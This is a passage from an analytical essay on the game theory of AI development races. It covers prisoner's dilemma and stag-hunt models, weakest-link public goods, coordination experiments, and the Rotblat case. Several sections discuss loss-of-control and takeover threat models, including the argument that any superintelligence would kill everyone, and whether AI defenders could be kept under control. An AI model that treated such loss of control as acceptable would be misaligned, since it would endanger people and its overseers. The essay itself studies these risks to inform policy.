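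Simulation games about AI races offer another kind of evidence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites an analysis of such games by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Role-play allows people to bargain, bluff and misread each other, which the equations leave out. But the designers decide how much a player gains from being first and how likely a disaster is, which are the quantities in dispute. The players also know that nobody will die if they lose control of a fictional AI. The games are therefore better at suggesting how a race might unfold than at establishing how often real governments would race.

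### Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In the original model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's success at full enmity. Much of the dispute over AI races is about what happens when a disaster can be far worse. A harm that large can make joint restraint better for an actor than racing while others hold back, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the game of distrust described earlier, known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

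In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, quotes at length. He thinks that if the United States and China both took the risk seriously, they would also see that economic and military supremacy was at stake, and that a state that fell months behind might never catch up. He therefore expects any treaty to be "extremely unstable", because it would be too easy for one side to break away and reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) first. He mentions both the incentive to break away and the fear that the other side will do so. Only the incentive makes this a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear could wreck a treaty even if both sides would rather keep it.

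In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, work out when each game applies. In their model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one reaches AGI first. The first gets A and the second gets a smaller amount, B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

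A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The country compares the value of that increase, (0.5 − x)(A − B), with c. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the increase is worth 2.4. The table gives a country's expected payoff for a small and a large value of c.

| | Both are careful | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | It is careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
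| c = 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| c = 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 2 | −0.4 |

With the small cost, a country does best by accelerating no matter what the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With the large cost, it does best by being careful if the other is careful too.

In both rows a country should accelerate if its rival does. This follows from the assumption that both countries face the full risk of catastrophe as soon as either accelerates, so a second country adds no danger by joining in. That assumption seems too pessimistic. If one hurried project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, two are probably more dangerous, at least while both are still running tests. A country that counted this extra danger might prefer to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

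Tan objected that the players in this model choose before the race begins. Abraham and colleagues partly answer this with a second version, in which the countries choose again each round, and earn returns from ordinary progress in AI, until one of them reaches AGI. If the small cost applies, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Even then, if each country commits to one speed until AGI arrives, joint care can be stable provided it brings sufficiently higher returns per round than accelerating alone. In the example, the difference has to exceed about 0.16 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 1.4 if the chance is 50%. So cooperation is harder to sustain when the countries think AGI is close. It is easier if they can punish a defector by accelerating for good. Abraham and colleagues also cite work by Han and colleagues on how rewards, punishments and sanctions between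 rivals can promote cooperation.

Careful development in the RAND model still ends with AGI. The LessWrong post asks whether two sides would agree not to build superintelligence at all. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get zero. A side that builds alone either wins or, with some probability, loses control of its AI and brings about a disaster for everyone. Building alone is then attractive only if that probability is below

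(value of winning) / (value of winning + harm of disaster).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a defender of racing, who roughly agrees and says that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold drops to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10% or more.

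This formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival, although that harm dominates most arguments for racing. If one side holds back, the other isn't in danger of losing, whether or not it builds. So a greater fear of defeat can't turn a game of distrust into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make each side less willing to trust the other.

The value of winning is harder to estimate than it looks in the formula. A commenter on the post points out that superintelligence might let the person making the decision live for an extremely long time. A leader who believed this would have a large personal stake in going ahead, and might value winning far more than the country would. The formula also treats the pause as permanent. Someone who expects it to collapse in a few years would give the pause a value below zero.

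Katzke and Futerman derive the same game from the assumptions of those who favour racing. They argue that racing to superintelligence makes sense only if the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of that advantage also makes the race dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres before the project was finished. An AI capable of defeating a great power could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the AI could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman therefore rank joint restraint far above racing alone. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

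This argument depends mostly on a second assumption, that states want above all to survive. For such a state, superiority is useful mainly as protection, which it no longer needs if its rival isn't building superintelligence. A state that wanted to dominate others might still rank racing alone first, even knowing all three dangers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that distrust could be enough to start a race. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, it will build its own.

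In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. A country might need a lead of many generations of AI, not one, to dominate its rivals, and the rivals could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, but a tie is a weak reason for restraint. Racing is still better if the other side races, by 1 to 0 in their numbers, so a country with even a slight doubt about its rival would do better to race. For the argument to work, joint restraint needs a higher payoff than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation has further benefits and that a country can make its rival less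 likely to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), calculates how harmful losing control of AI has to be for states to pause rather than race. In its model, two states either pause or race, and the winner of a race has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. C is the harm from losing control, measured in units of a safe victory. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the low level used in the paper's first example. Both states then race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a game of distrust, and above 8.9 each should pause even if the other races. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the 1.6 threshold falls to 0.8.

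A government that considered human extinction just twice as bad as a safe victory is good would therefore not face a prisoner's dilemma. But this result depends on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues derive rather loosely from surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5% risk and gained correspondingly less speed, the threshold would be 2.9. "Moratorium" is also too strong a word for what the model describes, since one of the two states still wins the contest when both pause. The model shows that careful development can be in a state's interest, but not that a state would give up superintelligence.

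The paper also argues that governments increasingly regard loss of control as costly, citing opinion polls, open letters and the founding of national AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a government can fund a safety institute and still believe that winning is worth the risk. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though readers can check the formulas for themselves.

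The paper's most useful addition may be the case where the two states are unequal, which the RAND model and the LessWrong post's main model leave out. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. The leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway and has a lot to lose. The laggard should race either way, since racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Removing all distrust would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

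## When restraint protects only if everyone restrains

The weakest-link problem arises among actors that all prefer joint restraint and would keep to it if they could count on one another. A state that would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused does not face this problem, because it isn't racing for lack of trust.

### How separate precautions add up

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. One of his examples was an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. In Brooks's retelling, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the whole island floods once the sea gets over any part of the wall, so everyone's protection equals the height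 of the lowest stretch. If three neighbours build walls of 2, 3 and 5 metres, all of them are safe from a rise of 2 metres, and the top 3 metres of the highest wall are wasted.

This is the weakest-link rule, under which protection depends on the smallest contribution, whereas under the best-shot rule it depends on the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates how such rules differ with the defences of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work, the sum of their efforts counts. If the wall's height varies, the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety depends on the best builder's effort, and the other builders' work is superfluous.

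Each rule gives people a different reason to do too little. In an invented example of Varian's model, five laboratories each value a safe outcome at 1 and pay 0.5 per unit of effort. With x units of effective effort, the chance of a safe outcome is P = 1 − e^(−x). Extra effort raises P at the rate 1 − P, so each further unit helps less than the one before. A laboratory deciding for itself stops when that rate equals its cost of 0.5, at P = 50%. If the sum of their efforts counts, the five together would want to continue until 5(1 − P) = 0.5, or P = 90%, because all five benefit from each unit. Under the weakest-link rule, all five must also pay for each unit, so the best joint result is only 50%.

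| What counts | Chance of safety when each laboratory decides alone | Best chance for all five together |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 50% | 90% |
| The minimum (weakest link) | Anything from 0% to 50% | 50% |
| The maximum (best shot) | 50%, if one laboratory does all the work | 90% |

When protection depends on the laboratories' total effort or on the greatest single effort, they *free-ride*, meaning they benefit from protection that others provide. Nobody can free-ride under the weakest-link rule, because a laboratory that does less than the others lowers its own protection too. The five laboratories can therefore reach the best joint result without an agreement. But zero effort by everyone is also an equilibrium, since no laboratory gains by making an effort alone.

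Safety research that developers share mostly fits the sum case, in which protection depends on the total contributed. A laboratory that publishes a better method for detecting deception in AI systems helps its competitors whether or not they publish anything, so each is tempted to let the others pay for research. Trust does not remove this temptation, because a laboratory that is sure the others will fund plenty of research has less reason to fund its own. Trust does help when the choice is whether to hold back a dangerous model, since a laboratory has more reason to hold back if it is sure the others will.

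The good result under the weakest-link rule also depends on the laboratories being alike. Suppose instead that three laboratories have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 per unit of effort. The one with the highest cost stops at a 50% chance of safety, and the other two have no reason to go further. The best joint result, which depends on the average cost, is 73%. Varian shows that adding actors whose costs vary makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very high cost. Adding them makes the system safer if safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, since the group is then more likely to include somebody with a low cost.

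Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, adds a category he calls mutual restraint, in which the good consists of states not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. The term describes what states contribute, but not how their contributions combine. If each test adds some fallout, every test avoided helps a little, and the benefit depends on the total number avoided. If a single release of a dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster, the weakest-link rule applies, because restraint by four laboratories out of five achieves nothing.

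### A game of assurance

In an illustrative game with invented payoffs, each actor either restrains itself or proceeds. If all restrain themselves, each gets 10. An actor that proceeds gets 4, whatever the others do. An actor that restrains itself while another proceeds gets 0, because it suffers the harm and has also given up its business.

This is a stag hunt, the game of distrust from the earlier sections, so "all restrain" and "all proceed" are both Nash equilibria. Every actor prefers the first, and nobody has misestimated the danger.

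What an actor does depends on how much it trusts the others. Let q be the probability, in its view, that any given one of them will restrain itself, and suppose that their choices are independent. With n actors, the chance that all the others restrain is q^(n−1), so restraint is worth 10 × q^(n−1) on average. It beats proceeding only if

q^(n−1) > 0.4.

| Number of actors | Lowest q at which restraint pays | Value of restraint if q is 90% |
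|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 95.3% | 1.4 |

In a group of five, 90% confidence that each of the others will show restraint is more than enough for an actor to do the same. In a group of twenty, an actor with the same confidence expects a payoff of 1.4 from restraint and 4 from proceeding, so it proceeds.

Danger also grows with the number of actors in this game, as it usually does with the curse and the race, but here it grows because all the other actors have to trust each additional one. If the others' choices were perfectly linked, so that they would either all restrain or all proceed, 40% confidence would be enough for a group of any size.

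A rumour about one competitor can undo restraint throughout the group. Suppose five laboratories each think every other laboratory is 85% likely to hold back. Restraint is then worth 5.2, and all five hold back. Now one laboratory hears that a rival is wavering and lowers its estimate for that rival to 60%. Restraint is now worth only 3.7 to that laboratory, so it proceeds. The other four see that restraint no longer protects anyone, and they proceed too.

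This game becomes a race if an actor that proceeds while all the others hold back gets 12 instead of 4, perhaps because it takes the whole market. Mutual restraint is then no longer an equilibrium, since each actor can get 12 rather than 10 by proceeding alone. Assurance cannot restore it, because even an actor certain that all the others will hold back does better to proceed.

The border lies at 10, where going ahead alone is worth as much as joint restraint. A smaller payoff for going ahead alone can still raise the confidence each actor needs in the others. If a lone proceeder gets 9, joint restraint remains an equilibrium, but with two actors, each must now be 80% confident that the other will hold back, instead of 40%. With five, each needs about 95% confidence in each of the others.

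### What happens when people play it

Hirshleifer thought that people would usually reach the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game, because nobody can free-ride in it. He and Harrison tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987), which predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules tested. When players moved at the same time, the results only partly matched the predictions.

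Most of the difficulty disappears when players move in turn, because a player who has seen the other contribute no longer has to wonder whether it will. Varian shows that only the best equilibrium then survives. Moving in turn would also help in the assurance game. If the first of two actors visibly and irreversibly restrains itself, the second gets 10 by doing the same and 4 by proceeding. AI developers can rarely restrain themselves irreversibly, since a laboratory that holds back a model this month can release it the next.

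The experiments also involved only two players, as Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, point out. A much harder test came from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put 14 to 16 undergraduates in a group and asked each to choose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to the others. In each round a player earned

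60 cents + 20 cents × the lowest choice in the group − 10 cents × the player's own choice.

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if someone else chose 1. Nobody could gain by undercutting the others, because a player who chose 6 while the rest chose 7 got $1.20 instead of $1.30. The players all had the same payoff table and learned the lowest choice after each round. The design therefore excluded private temptation and disagreement about the stakes, leaving only doubt about what the others would do.

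Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, summarises the results:

| Treatment | What the players did |
|---|---|
| Large group | First choices varied widely; 72% had reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Large group, effort free of charge | 84% chose 7 at once; 96% had reached it by the fifth round |
| Large group, cost of effort restored | 84% had reached effort 1 within five rounds |
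| Pairs, same partner throughout | 90% had reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | Choices drifted without a clear trend |

The rounds with free effort make it unlikely that the players had misunderstood the game. Almost everyone chose high effort when it carried no risk, and most of them went back to the lowest effort when the cost returned.

The payoffs in the assurance game explain much of the difference between large groups and pairs. Going one step higher costs 10 cents and earns 20 if nobody else chooses a lower number, so it pays only if the chance of that is at least 50%. A player therefore needs 50% confidence in one partner in a pair, but about 95% confidence in each of the other 15 players in a group of 16. Keeping the same partner also matters, since pairs with changing partners did much worse than fixed pairs. In a fixed pair, a player can choose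 7 at a loss for a round or two to teach the partner to do the same.

Another set of experiments by the same three economists, which Crawford also describes, replaced the lowest choice with the median, the choice in the middle of the group. Groups of nine did not collapse, and nearly all settled at the median from their first round. A single doubter can lower the minimum but hardly moves the median, so the collapse under the minimum rule probably had more to do with how choices were combined than with group size.

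Leading by example does not reliably solve this problem. Cartwright and colleagues tested it in groups of four with the same payoffs, letting one member choose publicly before the rest. Some groups reached high effort after their leader chose a high number, but most stayed low, and it made no difference whether leaders volunteered or were picked at random. Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers. They also cite an earlier experiment by Weber and others in which a leader read out a statement urging everyone to coordinate, which worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten. Other researchers have had more success by letting players communicate before choosing, temporarily raising the reward for coordination, or letting people decide whether to join the game.

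The people in these experiments played for small sums, and a few companies that know each other well have more ways to coordinate. They can talk, hire away one another's staff and sign contracts. But the players could recover from a bad round, while an actor that wrongly trusts its rivals with a catastrophic technology may get no second chance. The results are good evidence that distrust alone can ruin cooperation among people who all want the same outcome. Coordination often fails even in groups of four, so the small number of leading AI developers is little reason to expect them to coordinate. The experiments don't show how much real developers distrust each other, or whether they would rather win than have everyone hold back.

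### When nobody knows what care costs the others

The players in these experiments knew that effort cost everyone the same. A government or company usually has to guess how much its rivals would lose by restraining themselves. Barbieri and Malueg (2011) study this problem in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, using the example of countries that want to keep a common enemy from acquiring advanced weapons. The enemy will try the least guarded source, so the country that guards least determines how safe everyone is. Each country knows its own cost of guarding but not the others'.

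The game has many equilibria, including one in which nobody makes any effort, and even the best of them wastes opportunities. A country with low costs would like to guard its weapons well, but its effort is useless if another country has high costs and does little. Because that may happen, it does less than it would if it were sure that others would match its effort.

An example from Barbieri and Malueg shows how much protection is lost when countries don't know each other's costs. Protection is measured on a scale where 1 is what a country would choose if guarding were free. Each country's cost lies between 0 and 1, and half of all countries have costs below 0.25. A country with a cost of 0.25 would choose 0.75 if it were certain that the other would match it. In the best equilibrium for two countries with private costs, it chooses only 0.5. The expected level of protection is then 0.33,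 compared with 0.5 if both knew each other's costs. With three countries, the expected level is 0.4 if costs are public, but if they are private, all three choose no protection.

Full disclosure helps, and countries in the model have no reason to lie about their exact costs. Once every country has announced its cost, they all match the effort level that the highest-cost country prefers. If that country understated its cost, it would only commit itself to more effort than it wants. But when countries can reveal only whether their situation is broadly favourable, Barbieri and Malueg find that they cannot send sincere messages in equilibrium, presumably because even a high-cost country would like the others to be optimistic and try harder.

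This ignorance differs from the kind that drives the unilateralist's curse, because the countries agree about the value of protection and are uncertain only about each other. This uncertainty also complicates the finding that public information about capabilities can make a close race more dangerous. Information about what restraint costs can make restraint safer for actors that want it, even if information about who is ahead would make a race worse. An AI company's accounts and training records may reveal both kinds of information.

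### Whether AI safety is a weakest-link good

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, classifies AI problems partly by whether individual and collective interests diverge or converge. De Neufville and Baum also ask whether the goods involved are excludable or rivalrous, and whether the outcome depends on one actor or some combination of actors.

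In this classification, players' interests converge in the assurance game, but the good outcome depends on everyone. De Neufville and Baum reasonably consider collective action generally easier when interests converge. But how contributions combine can matter as much as whether interests conflict. In van Huyck and colleagues' experiments, the players' interests converged completely, and the large groups still ended near the worst possible result.

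The strongest case for treating AI safety as a weakest-link good comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, ninety-nine careful developers cannot make up for one that goes ahead. A careful developer also cannot save anyone by building its own superintelligence, because that would kill everyone too.

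If every developer believed this argument, proceeding would be worth no more to them than being careful while somebody else proceeds, so the 4 in the assurance game would become 0. Restraint would never be the worse choice, and no developer would need any confidence in the others. This corresponds to the rounds in which effort was free and almost everybody chose 7. Distrust can cause the disaster only if developers still expect to gain something by proceeding, such as several years of revenue before the dangerous point or a fair chance that the danger is not real. If the danger is real, a developer that proceeds because it thinks the book is wrong has made an estimation error. So Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that one builder is enough to cause the disaster, even if distrust is not the reason somebody builds.

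The opposing view is that careful actors can use AI to protect people from AI that others use carelessly. Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, and Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that one state will learn to control advanced AI and share its solution. In either case, safety would be partly a best-shot good, because the most capable defender could make up for the weakest link.

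Brooks makes a similar objection to the island story itself. He imagines a square island that two people share equally. The owner who worries more about the sea can build a wall around all of their own land, including the inland border, instead of relying on the neighbour's wall. Each owner then chooses their own level of protection, so where an inland wall is possible, one careless neighbour cannot flood everyone. Separate protection costs more in total because it requires five side-lengths of wall, three for the cautious owner and two for the neighbour, who also uses the inland wall, while a joint wall around the coast requires only four.

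Whether an AI company can protect itself when others don't take precautions probably depends on the danger. A company can fix the security flaws in its own systems before an attacker's AI finds them, even if other companies don't fix theirs. It is much harder to imagine how a company could protect itself against a superintelligence that can defeat every government.

In the assurance game, even an unreliable defence reduces how confident an actor must be in the others before it holds back. If an actor that holds back has a 20% chance of protecting itself completely when somebody else proceeds, its expected payoff in that case rises from 0 to 2. With five actors, the confidence it needs in each of the others falls from 79.5% to about 71%. If the chance of protection is 40% or more, restraint is at least as good as proceeding whatever the others do, so the actor no longer needs assurance. This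 assumes that the defence protects only the actor that has it. A defence that protects everyone also shields careless actors from the consequences of their carelessness, which could encourage more of it.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful developer reduces the danger by stopping, provided the others stop too. But if defence works, stopping may leave the world without its best protector. The second conclusion is convenient for any company that wants to continue, so it needs good evidence.

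Some of that evidence would concern the relative costs of attack and defence. In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, the result depends on each side's cost per unit of effort relative to what it has at stake. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything it can and still faces an attack. Researchers could estimate these costs for particular dangers by testing AI defenders against AI attackers and varying which side has the better model. If defence succeeds only when the defender's model is far more capable, it would offer little protection once careless developers caught up.

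Timing also matters, because a laboratory may find a countermeasure within weeks of discovering a danger while hospitals and power companies take a year to install it. If careless actors acquire the dangerous capability after six months, finding the countermeasure is a best-shot problem but installing it is a weakest-link problem. Records of how quickly capabilities spread and how quickly users adopt protections would help to show whether discovery or installation sets the limit.

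The dispute over superintelligence is mainly about whether even the most careful builder could control it. Repeated success in controlling AI systems that outperform their overseers would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and repeated failure despite full precautions would be evidence for it. Neither would be conclusive, because success with weaker systems might not carry over to much stronger ones.

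Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) encountered this difficulty in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where they used the book's argument to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the risks they accept. Direct measurements of a system can support a safety claim when uncertainty is low. When it is very high, they suggest, the support may have to come from structural and theoretical arguments. They also attribute to some developers a plan to rely on AI to solve AI safety, which they question unless that work gives the people in charge enough understanding to make the decisions themselves. The same condition applies to a defence that depends on AI, because its owners cannot rely on it for protection if they cannot tell whether the defending system is under their control.

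## Mixed cases and how to tell the structures apart

A laboratory that honestly underestimates its model's danger may also stand to earn billions from releasing it, and may suspect that a rival is about to release its own anyway. To diagnose such a case, it helps to know how much each of these causes adds to the others.

### Error and gain in one rule

In the model of honest error, an actor goes ahead if its estimate of the initiative's value to everyone is above zero. A simple extension, invented for illustration, adds the actor's private stake. The actor then goes ahead if

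true value + error + private stake > 0.

With five actors, a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, as before, the chance that someone proceeds is 57.8% when no actor has a stake. If each actor has a stake of 0.5, half the size of the harm, an error of +0.5 is enough to make an actor go ahead, and errors at least that large occur 30.9% of the time. All five hold back with probability 0.691^5, or 15.8%, so the chance that someone proceeds rises to 84.2%.

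| Private stake of each actor | Each uses its own estimate | All use the average estimate | Nobody makes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 84.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 86.8% | 100% |

The third column shows the effect of *pooling*, or combining the separate estimates into one before anyone decides. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so large mistakes become rare.

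A stake of 0.5 doesn't outweigh a harm of 1, so actors who know the truth won't go ahead. It adds risk only because a smaller mistake is then enough to make an actor go ahead. A stake of 1.5 does outweigh the harm, so all five actors would go ahead even if they knew the truth. In that case, pooling removes little of the risk, and perfect information removes none.

There is no single way to divide the 84.2% between error and the stake, because some of the disasters need both. Removing the errors eliminates the whole risk, while removing the stake lowers it by 26.4 percentage points, so the two reductions add up to more than the original risk. Someone who blames an AI release on bad judgement and someone who blames it on money may therefore both be right.

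Stakes also differ between actors. If only one of the five has a stake of 1.5 and the others have none, the chance that someone proceeds is 84.5%, about the same as when everyone has a stake of 0.5. Pooling their estimates raises this chance slightly, to 86.8%. The four actors without a stake almost never proceed on the pooled estimate, but the fifth proceeds more often because it is less likely to overestimate the harm and hold back by mistake.

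So far each actor has ignored what the others might do. If one release is enough to cause the full harm, an actor's own release adds nothing when somebody else also releases. An actor that thinks somebody else will release with probability p therefore adds an expected harm of only 1 − p by releasing. With a stake of 0.5, it goes ahead whenever p is above 50%, even if it knows exactly how harmful the initiative is.

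The honest errors of others can push p above that level. Among four actors with stakes of 0.5 and the usual errors, at least one proceeds 77% of the time. A fifth actor that has estimated everything correctly would therefore expect to add 0.23 units of harm by joining in, which is less than its stake. It goes ahead because it has no assurance that the others will hold back, since it rightly expects one of them to make a mistake. This isn't a race, because an actor's stake is the same whether it goes first or second.

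### Three tests

To find out which causes a case depends on, we can imagine removing one of them and ask whether the risk would remain.

| Suppose that | If the risk would disappear, it depends on | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| All the actors share one accurate estimate of the harm | Error | Risk assessments from before the decision; whether new test results changed it |
| Nobody gains by being first | The race | Whether precautions shrink as rivals catch up; how the actor behaves where it has no rivals |
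| Each actor is sure that the others will hold back | Distrust | Promises that depend on what others do; how the actor responds when a rival really stops |

A case can depend on more than one cause. The example with a stake of 0.5, for instance, also depends on error. The tests apply only if the initiative is harmful, because going ahead with a beneficial one is not a failure.

For the first test, the most useful evidence is disagreement among actors with similar information, especially if only the most optimistic of them acts. Agreement is harder to interpret. Bostrom and colleagues point out, in discussing who should vote on an initiative, that some people are unable to undertake it only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. Some of the people most worried about powerful AI may likewise never have founded a laboratory. The leaders of existing laboratories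 could then agree and still be more optimistic than most well-informed people.

Some disagreements would also remain even if everyone's estimates were accurate. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism, which four governments are thought to have known and kept secret. Bostrom and colleagues list this as an example of the curse. But the staff had considered that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, and had decided that weakening nuclear secrecy was worth that risk. A better forecast might have changed their minds, or they might have given more weight to public scrutiny than the governments did.

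The second test concerns gains from being first, which are only one kind of private stake. Bostrom and colleagues describe journalists who know the name of a murder suspect who has not yet been charged. The name becomes public if even one outlet decides that the public interest outweighs the risk to a fair trial, so publication becomes more likely as more journalists learn the name. This is the unilateralist's curse, but outlets also gain readers by being first. If they would still publish when none of them could beat the others to the story, the race isn't needed to explain the outcome.

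Science also combines the curse with a race. Bostrom and colleagues mention that scientists win honours and prizes for originality and for being first, and suggest that science may no longer discourage people from acting alone, which would make the curse more serious there. Prizes for being first also give scientists a reason to hurry, even when they have estimated the danger correctly.

The third test distinguishes a racer from a distrustful actor. Both go ahead while their rivals do, but if the rivals stop, the distrustful actor stops too, while the racer continues and tries to win. The test can rarely be applied, because rivals seldom stop in a way that anyone can verify. Promises to stop if everyone else does are much more common, but they are easy to make, and a company that wants to win can make one expecting never to have to keep it. A company gives better evidence that it is distrustful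 rather than racing if it opens itself to inspection or pays for ways to verify an agreement before it knows whether its rivals will join.

Motivated reasoning makes error and private gain hard to separate. A laboratory with a lot to gain may persuade itself that its model is safer than it is. In the illustrative rule, a bias of 0.5 in the estimate has the same effect as a stake of 0.5. Five actors with this bias and no conscious interest in the prize proceed 84.2% of the time. Pooling their estimates again lowers this to 13.2%, because averaging cancels independent errors but not a shared bias. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about majority votes, which reduce bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

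In principle the first test still works. A laboratory with a conscious stake of 1.5 would go ahead even if it knew the truth, while one whose estimate is 1.5 too high would stop once it accepted the truth. But the second laboratory may refuse to accept it for the same reason that its estimate was wrong. The second test may also fail to distinguish them, because taking away the prize would stop the first laboratory and might cure the other's wishful thinking too. The best evidence would probably come from comparing the laboratory's own assessment with one by outsiders who had the same data and nothing to gain.

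### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Early in 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat found that splitting uranium atoms releases neutrons, and realised that this could set off an enormous explosion. At first he resolved to tell nobody, but after the war began he confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al., who include him among their historical examples, say that he thus "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project. He meant to serve the common good, and other scientists may well have made the same discovery and kept quiet. He later came to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

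Rotblat's own explanation has more to do with a rival. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls thinking that if Hitler had the bomb, only a threat to retaliate could stop him from using it. Rotblat wanted a bomb "in order that it should not be used". In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that he would never have worked on it except out of fear of the Germans.

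An accurate estimate of the German programme would therefore have kept Rotblat out of bomb research, so his decision depended on an error. But the error doesn't fit the curse very well, because many of the scientists who started the work had the same fear, and comparing their views would not have corrected it. The people who could have corrected it were in Germany. Rotblat did seek a second opinion in August 1939 from his professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no mistake in the calculations. Wertenstein said he would not do such work himself, but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience.

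It is also unclear how much depended on Rotblat. He went to James Chadwick with a plan for the research and at first worked on his own in Liverpool. By 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had independently taken up the problem in Birmingham, so Britain would probably have had a bomb project without him.

The second test gives a mixed result. Rotblat saw no prize in being first, and a deterrent works even if it arrives second, as long as it arrives in time. But he expected a terrible loss if Germany alone had the bomb, which the standard race model represents as high enmity. Without that expectation, he would have had no reason to act.

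One historical case comes close to an experiment for the third test. In October 1944, Rotblat was at Los Alamos, the American laboratory designing the atomic bomb, when Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on one. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He stopped once he was sure the rival was not building a bomb, which is how a distrustful actor would behave, rather than a racer.

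The experiment didn't isolate a single cause, because other things had already shaken Rotblat. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a later essay, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally. He could also see that the war in Europe would probably end before the bomb was ready.

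The project carried on without Rotblat. When he asked other scientists why they had stayed, they most often cited scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Curiosity and career worries are private stakes unrelated to beating Germany. Many of these scientists joined because they feared a rival but stayed for other reasons, so a diagnosis that was correct in 1939 would have been out of date by 1944.

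### Whether there is a race or only people racing

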